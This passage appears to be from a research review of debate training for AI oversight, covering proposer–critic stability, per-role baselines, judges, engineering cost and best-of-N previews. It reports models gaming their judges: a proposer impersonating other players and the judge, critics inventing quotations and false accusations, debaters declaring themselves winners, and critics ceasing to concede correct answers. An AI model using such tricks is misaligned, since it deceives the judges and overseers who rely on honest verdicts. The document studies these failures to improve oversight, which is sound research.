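The players can also keep adapting to each other without either getting better. Suppose the critic learns to pick at details in long solutions, so the proposer writes shorter ones. The critic then complains about missing steps, and the proposer goes back to writing long solutions.

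A toy game shows why slower learning can help. One player chooses a number x and earns xy, and the other chooses y and earns −xy. The game is in balance when both numbers are zero. If each player moves a small step in the direction that pays best, with learning rate η, then

new x = x + ηy

new y = y − ηx

new x² + new y² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The players circle the balance point and drift further from it at every step. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, their distance from it grows by 64% in 100 steps. With η = 0.025, they need 400 steps to travel about as far around it, but the distance grows by only 13%. Language models are far more complicated, but the tradeoff is similar, since a lower learning rate can make training two opponents more stable but requires more steps.

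Sharing weights between the roles creates another problem, because every update that improves the critic also changes the proposer. Kenton and colleagues list this interference among the drawbacks of their method and note that using separate weights would double the memory needed. They did not measure how much harm the interference did.

The closest measurement comes from cooperative training. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a solver together with a verifier that either accepts a solution or asks for another attempt. With Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 59.0% with shared weights and 61.1% with separate weights. With Qwen3-8B, it was 62.3% with shared weights and 60.7% with separate weights. Sharing weights therefore did not consistently lower accuracy when both roles were rewarded for the same outcome. It could do more harm in debate, where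 the roles are rewarded for opposite outcomes.

### Scoring each role against its own average

One inexpensive remedy changes how the software scores responses. Many reinforcement learning methods convert each reward into an *advantage*, which is the reward minus a baseline, usually an average of recent rewards. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

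In an invented debate run, proposers earn 0.7 on average and critics earn 0.3. A solution that earns 0.6 is worse than usual, and a critique that earns 0.4 is better than usual:

| | Reward | Advantage with one baseline for both roles (0.5) | Advantage with a baseline for each role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Critique | 0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The shared baseline gives both advantages the wrong sign. These errors cancel out over enough samples, because adding a constant to every advantage doesn't change the average direction of the updates, but they add noise in a batch of realistic size.

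Feng and colleagues worked out how much a shared baseline can enlarge the updates for one role. If that role's rewards have mean μ_k and variance σ_k², and the rewards of all roles together have mean μ and variance σ², the average squared size of its updates grows by a factor of roughly

(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) ÷ σ²

This factor can become large in a team whose members act at different rates. In one experiment, three cooperating models with separate weights searched for information to answer questions. With a shared baseline, the team learned to stop calling its search agent and averaged 28.0% accuracy, compared with 43.8% when each role had its own baseline.

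For a debate with rewards r and 1 − r and equal numbers of samples from each side, the formula gives exactly 1 for both roles, because their rewards have the same variance and their averages are equally far from the common mean. The updates are no larger than they should be, but more of each one is noise. If the averages are 0.7 and 0.3 and each role's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, then σ_k² and (μ_k − μ)² are both 0.04, so half of the squared advantage comes from the misplaced baseline. If the critic improves until the averages are 0.1 and 0.9, with the same standard deviation, the share rises to 80%. A shared baseline therefore adds more noise as the gap between the two sides' average rewards grows.

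Liu and colleagues keep a running average b for each role in each game. After a game with result R, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, they calculate

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

advantage = R − b

Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe has an average reward, b, of 0.30. After a win, b becomes 0.335 and the advantage is 0.665. After a loss, b becomes 0.235 and the advantage is −1.235, so the expected win changes the model less than the unexpected loss.

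When the model trained on the raw results without these averages, it stopped reasoning. After 200 steps, its written reasoning had shrunk from about 3,500 characters to almost none, leaving an empty space followed by a move such as "bet". Accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150, and general reasoning fell from 44% to 40%. The gradients, which set the size and direction of the updates, spiked and then dropped to nearly zero, so the model was no longer learning. With the averages, the gradients' size stayed at about 0.1.

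The model without the averages had still learned to play the game, so a developer who tracked only wins could have missed the loss of its other abilities. In debate, a proposer could similarly remain competitive with the critic while getting worse at mathematics.

The comparison run had no baseline, which in a zero-sum game is nearly the same as having a shared one, because each winner's +1 cancels a loser's −1 and the common average is zero. The comparison is therefore close to a test of separate baselines against a shared one.

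A second experiment suggests that the collapse isn't inevitable. *MARSHAL* (2025) also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on simple games, and removed the separation between roles but kept its other training methods. As first player, the poker specialist's score fell only from 79.0 to 75.4 in the game it had trained on, but from 63.9 to 35.7 in a larger poker game it had never seen. The tic-tac-toe specialist improved from 75.3 to 82.7 as first player at its own game and lost about 5 points at Connect Four. In a cooperative card game, where both players share the reward, the loss was about 3 points.

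Scoring the roles separately adds almost no compute, so there is little reason not to do it. Google DeepMind's method of sampling several alternatives for the same turn has a similar effect, because it compares solutions with other solutions and critiques with other critiques.

The rest of self-play costs more. Each early *SPIRAL* experiment collected 51,200 turns of play and took about 25 hours on eight H100 chips. That is about 200 GPU hours, or $500 at the rate of $2.50 per GPU hour assumed earlier. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the rules of the game determined the reward exactly, whereas a debater can also win by fooling the judge.

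### What Google DeepMind did to keep its run stable

Kenton and colleagues used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, with half for training and half for validation. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

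The RLAIF baseline went conspicuously wrong. In one published problem, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, so that the only thing that matters is which of letters 1 to 7 are left, and answered 2⁷ = 128.

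The secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the leftover letters are typed. If k letters are left over, there are k + 2 possibilities instead of one, and the total is 704. After its wrong answer, the proposer added remarks for the other players, including one that "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob is the critic and this run had no critic. The judge accepted the solution.

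Such impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's approval kept rising while the answers became less accurate.

With a critic in the game, the proposer did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The researchers divided the learning rate by four to keep the two players stable, and they used roughly half of each batch to train the critic. As a result, debate took more steps to reach its peak.

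Other things being equal, a model trained at a quarter of the learning rate needs about four times as many steps to move its weights equally far, and here each step gave the proposer only half as many examples. Debate could therefore have needed several times the compute of the RLAIF baseline to reach its peak, mostly because of slower learning rather than longer transcripts. Kenton and colleagues report progress as a percentage of the run, so the exact multiple isn't public.

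They also limited the critic's visible reply, but not its private reasoning, to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, with a penalty that grew with each word over the limit. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The judge apparently took length as a sign of quality. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy held steady. The critic in the Qwen experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also learned to win with spurious objections.

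Instructions could not replace these limits. The standard prompt described the critic as an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded, because conceding reduced its reward. Training could also override instructions in ways that helped the developer. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, accuracy still recovered to about its usual peak, with or without a critic.

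Kenton and colleagues tested for cycling by saving copies of the model during training and pairing each proposer with critics from slightly earlier and later in the run. Newer proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and newer critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. After that, neither clearly improved, and there was no obvious sign of cycling. But the paired copies were at most 5% of the run apart, so the test could have missed a slower cycle, in which the critic loses the ability to counter a trick from much earlier in training.

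### Two points at the peak, and perhaps more afterwards

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF baseline | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Debate with one critique | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

Putting these figures into the formula for the share of the gap recovered gives

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 0.45

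Debate thus closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the answer key, a gain of only 2.11 points. The percentage is sensitive to the RLVR figure, which comes from a single run. It would be 66% if the true RLVR peak were at the bottom of its 95% interval, and 34% if the peak were at the top, about 78.75%.

Kenton and colleagues consider the two points less important than what happened after the peak, when accuracy declined under the RLAIF baseline and levelled off under debate. They located the peaks with the answer key, which a developer who needs an AI judge doesn't have. The developer can't use the reward to find the peak either, because it keeps rising as the answers get worse.

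Comparing debate with the baseline's peak score assumes that the developer stops training the baseline at the best moment. Suppose the baseline peaks at 72.6% and falls to 66% (an invented figure) by the end of the run, while debate stays at 74.7%. Debate then leads by about 2 points at the baseline's peak, but by almost 9 points for a developer who trains to the end.

A developer could stop training early without a full answer key by paying experts to check a few hundred answers at intervals, or by reading some of the output. Anyone who read ten solutions from the late baseline would have noticed the impersonated judge. But checks like these might miss less obvious tricks, and experts may be unable to grade the work that debate is meant for.

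If the runs were about equally long, the lower learning rate means that the debate proposer had changed much less by the end than the baseline proposer, so some of its steady accuracy could come from gentler training and not from the critic. Three observations count against this as the whole explanation: debate reached a higher peak, the proposer had apparently stopped improving well before the end, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. An RLAIF run at the reduced rate would settle the question, but Kenton and colleagues don't report one.

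Two cheaper changes to the single-model run were tested. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster exploitation, and making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered the peak.

Debate was less stable with a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited it to 50 words, its verdicts deteriorated even with a critic. The critic had begun to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the proposer had misread the problem. Letting the proposer reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge, though this extra turn did not help when the judge was normal. A developer with a weak judge may therefore need longer debates to keep training stable.

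### What eight runs can support

Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. For instance, if there were four attempts at each problem and they always agreed, the margin of error would double and the probability would fall to about 93%.

The calculation also pools runs with different settings. The three baseline runs differ only in their random seed. Of the four debate runs, three each use a different word limit and the fourth uses a different prompt for the critic. The researchers found similar peaks and about as much variation among the debate runs as among the baseline runs, which is some evidence that none of the word limits was a lucky choice. But each debate setting was run with only one seed, so the results don't show how often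 a given setting would fail.

The table omits the early runs that collapsed. This doesn't bias the comparison for developers who already know the right word limit and learning rate, but for those who have to find them, the cost of training includes the failed runs.

It is also unclear why debate levelled off below RLVR. One clue comes from a test in which only the critic trained, this time with the answer key. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or because the judge rarely changed them. The critic evidently had more knowledge than it could convey to the judge, so a better judge might raise debate's final performance more than further training of the debaters would.

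Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between reward on training problems and reward on new validation problems was much smaller with an AI judge than with the answer key. When they trained on a fifth of the data, the gap widened considerably for RLVR, which uses the answer key, and only slightly for the AI-judged baseline. Their explanation is that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while a mathematical technique works on only some. If so, a few exploitable problems in a large training set might be enough to teach a general habit of fooling the judge.

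These results all come from competition mathematics, where the judge only had to decide whether a final answer was right. On questions of taste or judgment, the judge would have no firm fact to rely on when the critic became persuasive. The judge and the debaters were also related models from the same company, so a human judge or a different kind of model might fail in other ways.

### The prover–estimator experiment

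The prover–estimator game that Guan and Hou tested starts with the claim that a particular answer to a QuALITY question is correct. The prover splits this claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each one a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim to split further, ideally the one where the estimator is most wrong. The process repeats until a subclaim is simple enough to check. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash checked each of these claims several times, and the majority decided.

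The estimator pays a penalty called the *Brier score* on each subclaim:

penalty = (y − p)²

Here p is the probability the estimator assigns to a subclaim, and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.01 if the subclaim is true and 0.81 if it is false. An estimator that always assigns 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 every time. The prover earns reward by finding subclaims where the estimator is badly wrong and by reaching correct final answers.

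Both players started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B but had separate weights, so they couldn't interfere with each other as the DeepMind players could. The estimator learned from the checked subclaims in each of up to 100 iterations. The prover learned by reinforcement in every fifth iteration, so it had at most 20 rounds of updates.

Neither the estimator nor the prover made clear progress. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and its Brier score was only slightly steadier than in a comparison run without training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Larger models with 3 and 8 billion parameters gave similar results, and the 8-billion-parameter run needed 200 GB of GPU memory and four days for 120 iterations.

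In a debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the last had no direct connection to the first. The estimator's answers stayed near 0.5 at every level, even though its input included the whole passage.

Guan and Hou say that the players converged to degenerate strategies, but the prover's *KL divergence*, which measures how far its behaviour has moved from that of the original model, stayed almost flat. They conclude that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. If so, the incoherent subclaims are what a small model writes without effective training, not a result of competition.

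Because the prover hardly changed, the estimator had an ordinary supervised task and a nearly stationary opponent, yet it still didn't improve. Its failure is therefore unlikely to have been caused by an opponent that changed too fast. The experiment gives little evidence on the dangers of training two players together, because at most one of them was changing much.

### Whether scale explains the failure

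Two arguments support the claim that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Larger models did no better, and each failure corresponds to an assumption of the theory that didn't hold: the estimator wasn't calibrated, the subclaims didn't fit together, the prover didn't respond to its incentives, and the final checks were noisy.

The second argument doesn't rule out scale as the explanation, because small models are likely to be bad at splitting a claim about a 5,000-token story into coherent parts and estimating whether each part is true. Both tasks require good reading comprehension. Guan and Hou themselves call for more advanced models in response to the transcript.

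The larger runs are more relevant, but they increased the size of the model without adding much training, so they can't show what a large model would learn. On the same schedule, 120 iterations would give the 8-billion-parameter prover 24 rounds of updates. The *SPIRAL* models trained for 400 steps, and the Qwen debaters had passed about 50 before their judge's verdicts deteriorated.

Other experiments suggest that size alone isn't the explanation. Liu and colleagues improved a 4-billion-parameter model through self-play in a game whose rules gave exact rewards. Arnesen and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate QuALITY questions more persuasively, after training it to imitate thousands of good speeches. The first model had a reliable reward and the second had a competent starting point, both of which the prover lacked.

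So Guan and Hou may be right that more parameters alone wouldn't have fixed their experiment. But their broader diagnosis, that the game's incentives don't match the way models learn, needs evidence from players that are learning. They describe a trained single-model baseline but present baseline results only for players that didn't train, so a fault in the basic training setup is still possible.

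One check that would take little compute is to replace the estimator with one that always answers 0.5. This estimator would be far off on any subclaim that is plainly true or plainly false, and a prover with a working reward should soon learn to find such subclaims. If the prover couldn't beat this fixed opponent, the problem would be the reward, the model or the amount of training, and no method for stabilising two learners would fix it.

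## How much engineering work debate training required

None of the teams that trained debaters reported how many hours the work took. Their accounts of what they built, repeated and abandoned suggest that most of the work went into finding suitable questions, preparing a judge and getting models to argue sensibly. A project that trained a single model would have needed much of this too. The work specific to debate was mainly writing software for two roles and searching for settings that kept either side from dominating.

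In small experiments, engineering work probably costs more than compute. At an assumed $100 an hour, one engineer's 40-hour week costs $4,000, more than the estimated compute bill for twelve runs of the Qwen experiment. Two researchers worked on that experiment during a mentoring programme, so their time almost certainly cost more than the training.

### Anthropic's tests before training

Radhakrishnan's 2023 project dropped rebuttals because earlier models at Anthropic couldn't sustain them. This also simplified the software, since each debater wrote only one speech and credit for a win didn't have to be assigned to particular turns.

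Reinforcement learning was expensive and slow, so Radhakrishnan first checked that prompted models met three conditions:

- The debater could write reasonable arguments for both answers, without refusing to defend the wrong one or becoming confused.
- Picking the most convincing of a larger number of samples steadily raised the debater's Elo rating.
- A judge who read the arguments beat one who saw only the question and answers, even if the second judge could reason step by step.

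The Elo condition was an easy way to check in advance whether training was likely to make a debater win more often. If selecting for persuasiveness hadn't done so, rewarding it in training probably wouldn't have either.

This preview needed even less computation because the judge scored each candidate speech against a dummy opponent that merely asserted the other answer. With 16 candidates per side, this takes 32 verdicts per debate, while comparing every speech with every opposing speech takes 256. The New York University group later paired each candidate with two simulated opposing speeches, which would take 64 verdicts. Scoring against a dummy favours speeches that sound convincing alone over speeches that remain convincing against a real argument.

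Radhakrishnan trained the debater only after that, first with a fixed judge and later with a judge that was also learning. Anthropic also had to add the preference-model reward and run more experiments before finding that later teams could leave the reward out.

### Getting open models to debate

The New York University group described its early work in a preliminary report in 2024, before Arnesen and colleagues published their results later that year. The group wanted to use open models and share its code so that researchers outside the large companies could study debate training. This meant starting with weaker debaters than Claude 2.

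The group used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, and a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. To fit each model on a single A100 chip, the group *quantized* them, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. This shrank Mixtral's roughly 47 billion parameters from about 94 GB, which exceeds the 80 GB of memory on the larger version of the A100, to about 23 GB.

Neither model could debate well before fine-tuning. Both rambled and often ran out of space before reaching their main argument. When asked to debate, they seemed to imitate a high-school debater, opening with "Good morning, judge". Fine-tuning on only 102 transcripts of human debates made them briefer, more combative and better at using evidence, but they also picked up slang. Adding transcripts of debates between GPT-4-Turbo models, which brought the total to 969, reduced the slang.

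The group took these debates from earlier work, which saved it a great deal of labour. The human debates came from the study by Michael and colleagues, whose debaters had taken part over several months, and the others came from Khan and colleagues.

### Preparing the judge

Finding a judge also took work. Khan and colleagues had found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did no better than chance, and the New York group's informal tests of GPT-3.5 and smaller open models were also discouraging. Letting the judge reason step by step didn't help. GPT-4-Turbo did best, but it was overconfident and easy to fool.

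Two simple tricks each raised the judge's error rate by 10 percentage points. In the first, the debater arguing for the wrong answer began and ended its speech by repeating the full question and stating that its answer was correct. In the second, that debater ended its speech with the line the judge was supposed to write, declaring itself the winner. A debater could easily have discovered either trick during training.

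The group fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as the judge through OpenAI's commercial service. Training it on human judges' verdicts gave better calibration than training it on the correct answers, probably because the verdicts came with a level of confidence. Accuracy on debates between equal models rose from 69% to 74%, and the Brier score fell from 0.29, which is worse than always answering 50%, to 0.17. After fine-tuning, neither trick worked on the judge.

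The main experiment required a lot of preparation, but little of it was specific to debate. Half of the judge's training examples were consultancies, which have only one speaker, and a judge that believes whatever it reads is an even bigger problem there than in debate.

### An early result that the baselines reproduced

The preliminary report covered debates with one speech per side. The group created 16 debaters of different strengths by combining four models with four best-of-N settings. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill, which on its own would have looked like a success for debate.

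Double consultancy showed almost the same rise, and its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from debate's (p = 0.38). The early evidence therefore gave no reason to prefer training against an opponent over training consultants and showing the judge both sides.

Adding this baseline was some of the most useful engineering in the project, and it took few resources because the group didn't have to train any more models.

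An automated search for differences between the models' speeches was less informative than counting quotations, a measure that Arnesen and colleagues kept in the final paper. In the search, GPT-4-Turbo proposed differences and then tested whether those differences could be used to tell which model had written a speech. It found, for instance, that models trained partly on GPT-4-Turbo's debates had a more neutral tone, which mostly reflects the training data.

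The group expected an opponent to help once debaters could answer each other, so it extended the software to two speeches per side and built the branching rollouts. The final paper found an advantage for debate, but none from the second speech. Much of the extra work therefore produced no measurable gain in accuracy, although the group could hardly have known this without trying.

Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters with direct preference optimization (DPO) to save engineering work. The standard alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), requires generating new text throughout the run and usually training a second network to predict rewards. Even with DPO, they had to search for suitable learning rates and other settings.

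### Prompts, questions and software in 2026

By 2026, models could argue coherently when prompted, and neither Google DeepMind nor the Qwen experimenters describe training models to imitate example debates. More of the effort went into prompts and questions.

Elasky and colleagues call debate and consultancy "prompt-heavy", and one of their results shows how much the wording can matter. They used a large Qwen3.5 model as debater and a smaller one as judge on programming problems, and measured how well the judge separated right solutions from wrong ones. Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points with their main prompt, but by only 7.3 points with a simpler one. A team that spends longer on its debate prompts than on its consultancy prompts could therefore mistake the effect of that extra work for an advantage of debate.

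Careful prompt wording may matter less after a long training run. Kenton and colleagues found that the critic ended up behaving the same way whether its prompt asked for honesty or for the strongest case against the solution. The Qwen experimenters also suspected that the effect of their prompts would fade with more training. They refined those prompts on debates run before training, because training runs were too expensive for trial and error.

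Elasky and colleagues struggled to find good questions. They abandoned the programming benchmarks BigCodeBench and APPS and the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH because too many of the answer labels were wrong. They rejected at least four others, including ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, because their models already solved nearly every correctly labeled question. They kept one set of olympiad problems only after correcting many of its labels themselves.

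Wrong labels hide real gains. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random, then

measured difference = (1 − 2e) × true difference

With 10% of labels wrong, a true gain of 5 points shows up as 4. If the questions are so easy that the proposer is right 95% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer is 95% accurate, and a critic can add little.

The Qwen experiment ran into this second problem. Kenton and colleagues think the model had largely mastered the MATH problems from the start, and that this led the experimenters to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Google DeepMind didn't need to do this because it had a harder private collection of problems. After publishing, the Qwen experimenters were still looking for questions that were easy to score but left room for improvement. They found that developers had already trained their models heavily on many of the obvious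 candidates.

Researchers do much of this work only to measure the result. A developer using debate on tasks without an answer key wouldn't have labels to correct, but would need another way to find out whether training had worked.

Some formats also failed. Elasky and colleagues tried having two models each propose a solution, then dropped the idea because a debater judged only on its own answer had no reason to engage with the other's. The Qwen experimenters found that their two debaters often proposed essentially the same solution, then agreed or argued about trivial details. Both teams settled on a proposer and a critic.

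Hosted training services can handle some of the software work. In a comment on the post by Elasky and colleagues, Julian Michael wondered whether Tinker, the service used in the Qwen experiment, would make self-play easier to run. Tinker did let a small team train a 30-billion-parameter model without managing its own hardware. But the team later moved to another system to make training faster and cheaper, which presumably meant redoing some of the setup.

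Kenton and colleagues built on a company's training software, but debate still made the software more complicated. They also tried allowing draws, which performed no better than the RLAIF baseline and sometimes worse.

### What has to be repeated

Between its preliminary report and final paper, the New York University group kept the hidden-story task, the consultancy baselines and its two sources of example debates. It switched its debaters to Llama 3, so it had to repeat the imitation training. It also put together a new set of transcripts for the judge. Another company had already extended the version of Llama 3 it used to read texts as long as the stories, so the group did not have to do this itself.

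Arnesen and colleagues designed their code for others to read and extend, and published it, so anyone repeating or varying the hidden-story experiment can start from it. But its story prompts, quotation checks and DPO pairs are of little use for the 2026 training experiments, which used open-ended mathematics and live reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's training algorithm and problems are private, so other teams would have to recreate them from the paper's description.

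| Work | When a team has to repeat it | Does a single-model project need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding questions with reliable answers | For a new task, or when models outgrow the old questions | Yes |
| Choosing and calibrating a judge | For a new judge or a different kind of transcript | Yes |
| Teaching the model to argue from examples | For a new model that can't already debate | Only for consultancy |
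| Writing prompts | For a new task or format | Yes, but for fewer roles |
| Software for several turns and opposite rewards | For a new training system | No |
| Balancing the two sides | Possibly for every new model, judge or task | No |
| Reading transcripts for signs of judge exploitation | For every run | Yes |

Arnesen and colleagues put their consultants through almost all the same stages as their debaters, and searched separately for the consultants' settings. A team that wanted only a trained consultant would therefore have saved fairly little engineering work by leaving out debate.

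An RLAIF baseline is simpler than debate. The model only has to solve the problem, so it needs no example debates, critic prompt or word limit for critiques. But once the model starts exploiting the judge, the developer has to look for a fix, and both fixes that Kenton and colleagues built did worse than the original baseline.

Balancing the two sides is the debate-specific work that a new project would most likely have to repeat. The exact word limit didn't seem critical in Google DeepMind's runs, but the researchers haven't reported using the same settings with another model family or on a task outside mathematics. It's therefore unclear how much of the tuning a second project could skip.

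## Whether cheaper methods give the same gain

Leaving the critic untrained avoids having to balance two learners. In experiments that sampled or prompted models without updating any weights, an untrained critic gave most of the benefit of debate. Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer against frozen critics and found no benefit, but they published only one sentence about it.

### Choosing arguments instead of training debaters

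Khan and colleagues showed in 2024 that more persuasive arguments could help a judge even when the debaters had no training in debate. A second model, prompted to anticipate the judge, chose the best of 16 versions of each argument, so a three-round debate required generating 96 arguments instead of six. AI judges of these debates were 76% accurate and people 88%. With a single consultant instead of two debaters, and the same selection method, AI judges were 54% accurate and people 78%.

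The researchers also ran a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their skill. Selecting for persuasiveness, which needs no answer key, therefore raised judge accuracy too. But the choice of model mattered most. Best-of-N made debaters more persuasive than revising their arguments in response to critiques did.

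All of these results came from questions about stories the judge could not see, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found weaker effects on other tasks later that year. Both studies measured judge accuracy, so neither shows whether selection improves a model's own answers.

### How nested best-of-N imitates self-play

Arcadia Alignment adapted best-of-N in 2026 to preview how self-play would affect proposer accuracy. *Nested* best-of-N selects winning responses for both players:

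1. The model writes N solutions to a question and M critiques of each solution.
2. The judge reads each solution with each of its critiques and gives the probability that the solution is correct.
3. For each solution, the software calculates the average score if the critic draws m critiques and uses the most damaging one.
4. It then calculates how often the proposer would submit each solution if it drew n of them and kept the one with the highest score from step 3.
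5. The answer key shows how often the submitted solution is right.

Setting m to 1 gives a static critic, and a larger m imitates a critic that has learned to win. In an invented example with two solutions and two critiques of each, the judge's scores are:

| | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average with a static critic (m = 1) | Average with an optimized critic (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
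| Right solution | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Wrong solution | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.525 |

The optimized critic draws twice and may draw the same critique both times, so it uses the more damaging one with probability 3/4. For the wrong solution, this gives 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.525.

If the proposer also draws twice, it submits the higher-scoring solution 75% of the time. The wrong solution scores higher against the static critic, so proposer accuracy is 25%. The right solution scores higher against the optimized critic, so accuracy is 75%. If a real experiment gave this result, it would be a good reason to train the critic.

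With N solutions ranked from the worst (r = 1) to the best (r = N), the proposer submits the one at rank r with probability

(r ÷ N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

Arcadia Alignment used pools of 50 solutions and 50 critiques, and usually set n and m to 10. At these settings, the proposer submits its highest-scoring solution only 18% of the time and one of its top five 65% of the time. This fairly mild selection was enough to raise the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points.

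### Adding a critic and optimizing it

Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters in the main experiments. The judge was a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, which answered only "yes" or "no", and the score was its probability of answering "yes". The 28 questions were programming problems, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and proofs in the formal language Lean. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly at most 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

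Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by 20 points. On the programming problems, the same selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, a small case of judge exploitation. Adding one round of criticism mostly reversed this, lowering approval and raising accuracy. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer further improved results on the programming problems and puzzles but worsened them on the Lean proofs.

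Optimizing the critic made almost no difference to proposer accuracy in any of the three domains. In programming with rebuttals, a stronger critic seemed to help a little once the proposer was also under stronger selection, but the effect was too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

Giving the proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used did not match the gains from debate on programming or puzzles, but it did better than debate on Lean. Letting the judge reason before voting raised accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise changed little. The pattern also held for other debaters and judges, and for 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet got right only some of the time.

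Some individual questions show large effects that are hidden in the averages. Optimizing the critic raised accuracy on half of the ten programming problems, because stronger critics were better at working out a numerical counterexample. One problem asks how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. Sonnet had guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1) from a single worked example. In a weak critique, the critic tried two arms of length one, got 6, and noted that the formula also gives 6. The judge put the chance that the solution was correct at 59%. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 for the same case, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

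The true value is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first endpoint and, on average, four more to reach the other. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails, but its own arithmetic was also wrong. The judge had to answer in one word, so it could hardly have checked the arithmetic.

On another problem, about choosing machines, even the strongest critic couldn't find a working counterexample, and optimizing the critic lowered accuracy. A critic that wins more often improves accuracy only if it wins by finding real errors.

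A follow-up posted with Arcadia Alignment's results separated two effects of sampling more critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while selecting the harshest critique added very little, except on programming with rebuttals. This affects how to interpret the main result, because with m = 1 the calculation averages over all 50 critiques of a solution, so the "static critic" draws on much more information than a single prompted critique would provide.

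In a training run, some of this averaging happens anyway, because the proposer learns from thousands of noisy verdicts. A developer who uses best-of-N on live questions, however, would have to pay for the extra critiques.

Two limitations also weaken the null result. As selection gets stronger, the estimates depend more on a handful of critiques, so small gains from a better critic would be hard to detect. The group also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. The critic therefore had to start listing flaws before checking whether they were real, and it sometimes retracted several before reaching a real one, which lowered the judge's confidence in it. A critic that could reason first might have gained more from optimization.

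### What best-of-N costs

The full method takes about 52,500 model calls per question, because each of the 50 solutions has 50 critiques and each critique has 20 rebuttals. Arcadia Alignment estimated the cost at around $500 per question with Sonnet, plus about $3 for the judge. At that rate, all 28 questions would cost $14,000, or 56 times the estimated $250 for a training run with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

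Nearly all of the cost comes from the rebuttals. Without them, a question needs 2,550 calls and would cost roughly $24 at the same average price of about one cent per call. The number of calls multiplies with every extra turn, so the method quickly becomes impractical for longer debates.

So the method doesn't cost less than training, but it saves engineering work and avoids failed runs. Researchers can use a strong commercial model without access to its weights, and they don't have to tune a learning rate or keep a run stable. Once they have sampled the debates for a question, they can recalculate the result for any strength of proposer or critic without generating more text, whereas training would need a new run for each combination. Arcadia Alignment presents the method as a way to decide which debate formats are worth a training run, and $14,000 could be good value to a company planning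 a much larger one.

A developer using best-of-N instead of training would need far fewer samples. At the prices and text limits of the Qwen experiment, a solution costs about $0.0006 and a critique about $0.0008, excluding the judge. Ten solutions would therefore cost 1.4 cents per question with one critique each, or 8.6 cents with ten critiques each. One hundred steps of training with one critique cost about $149 on the same basis. That would pay for best-of-10 on about 11,000 questions with one critique per solution, or fewer than 1,800 with ten.

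Training is cheaper beyond that number of questions if it gives the same accuracy. The break-even point would be much higher for a large model with an expensive training run, especially if training took several attempts.

### When one critique is enough

Elasky and colleagues studied the narrower question of whether a critic helps a weak judge tell right answers from wrong ones. They tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles. The critic read each solution and argued for or against it, depending on whether it agreed. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

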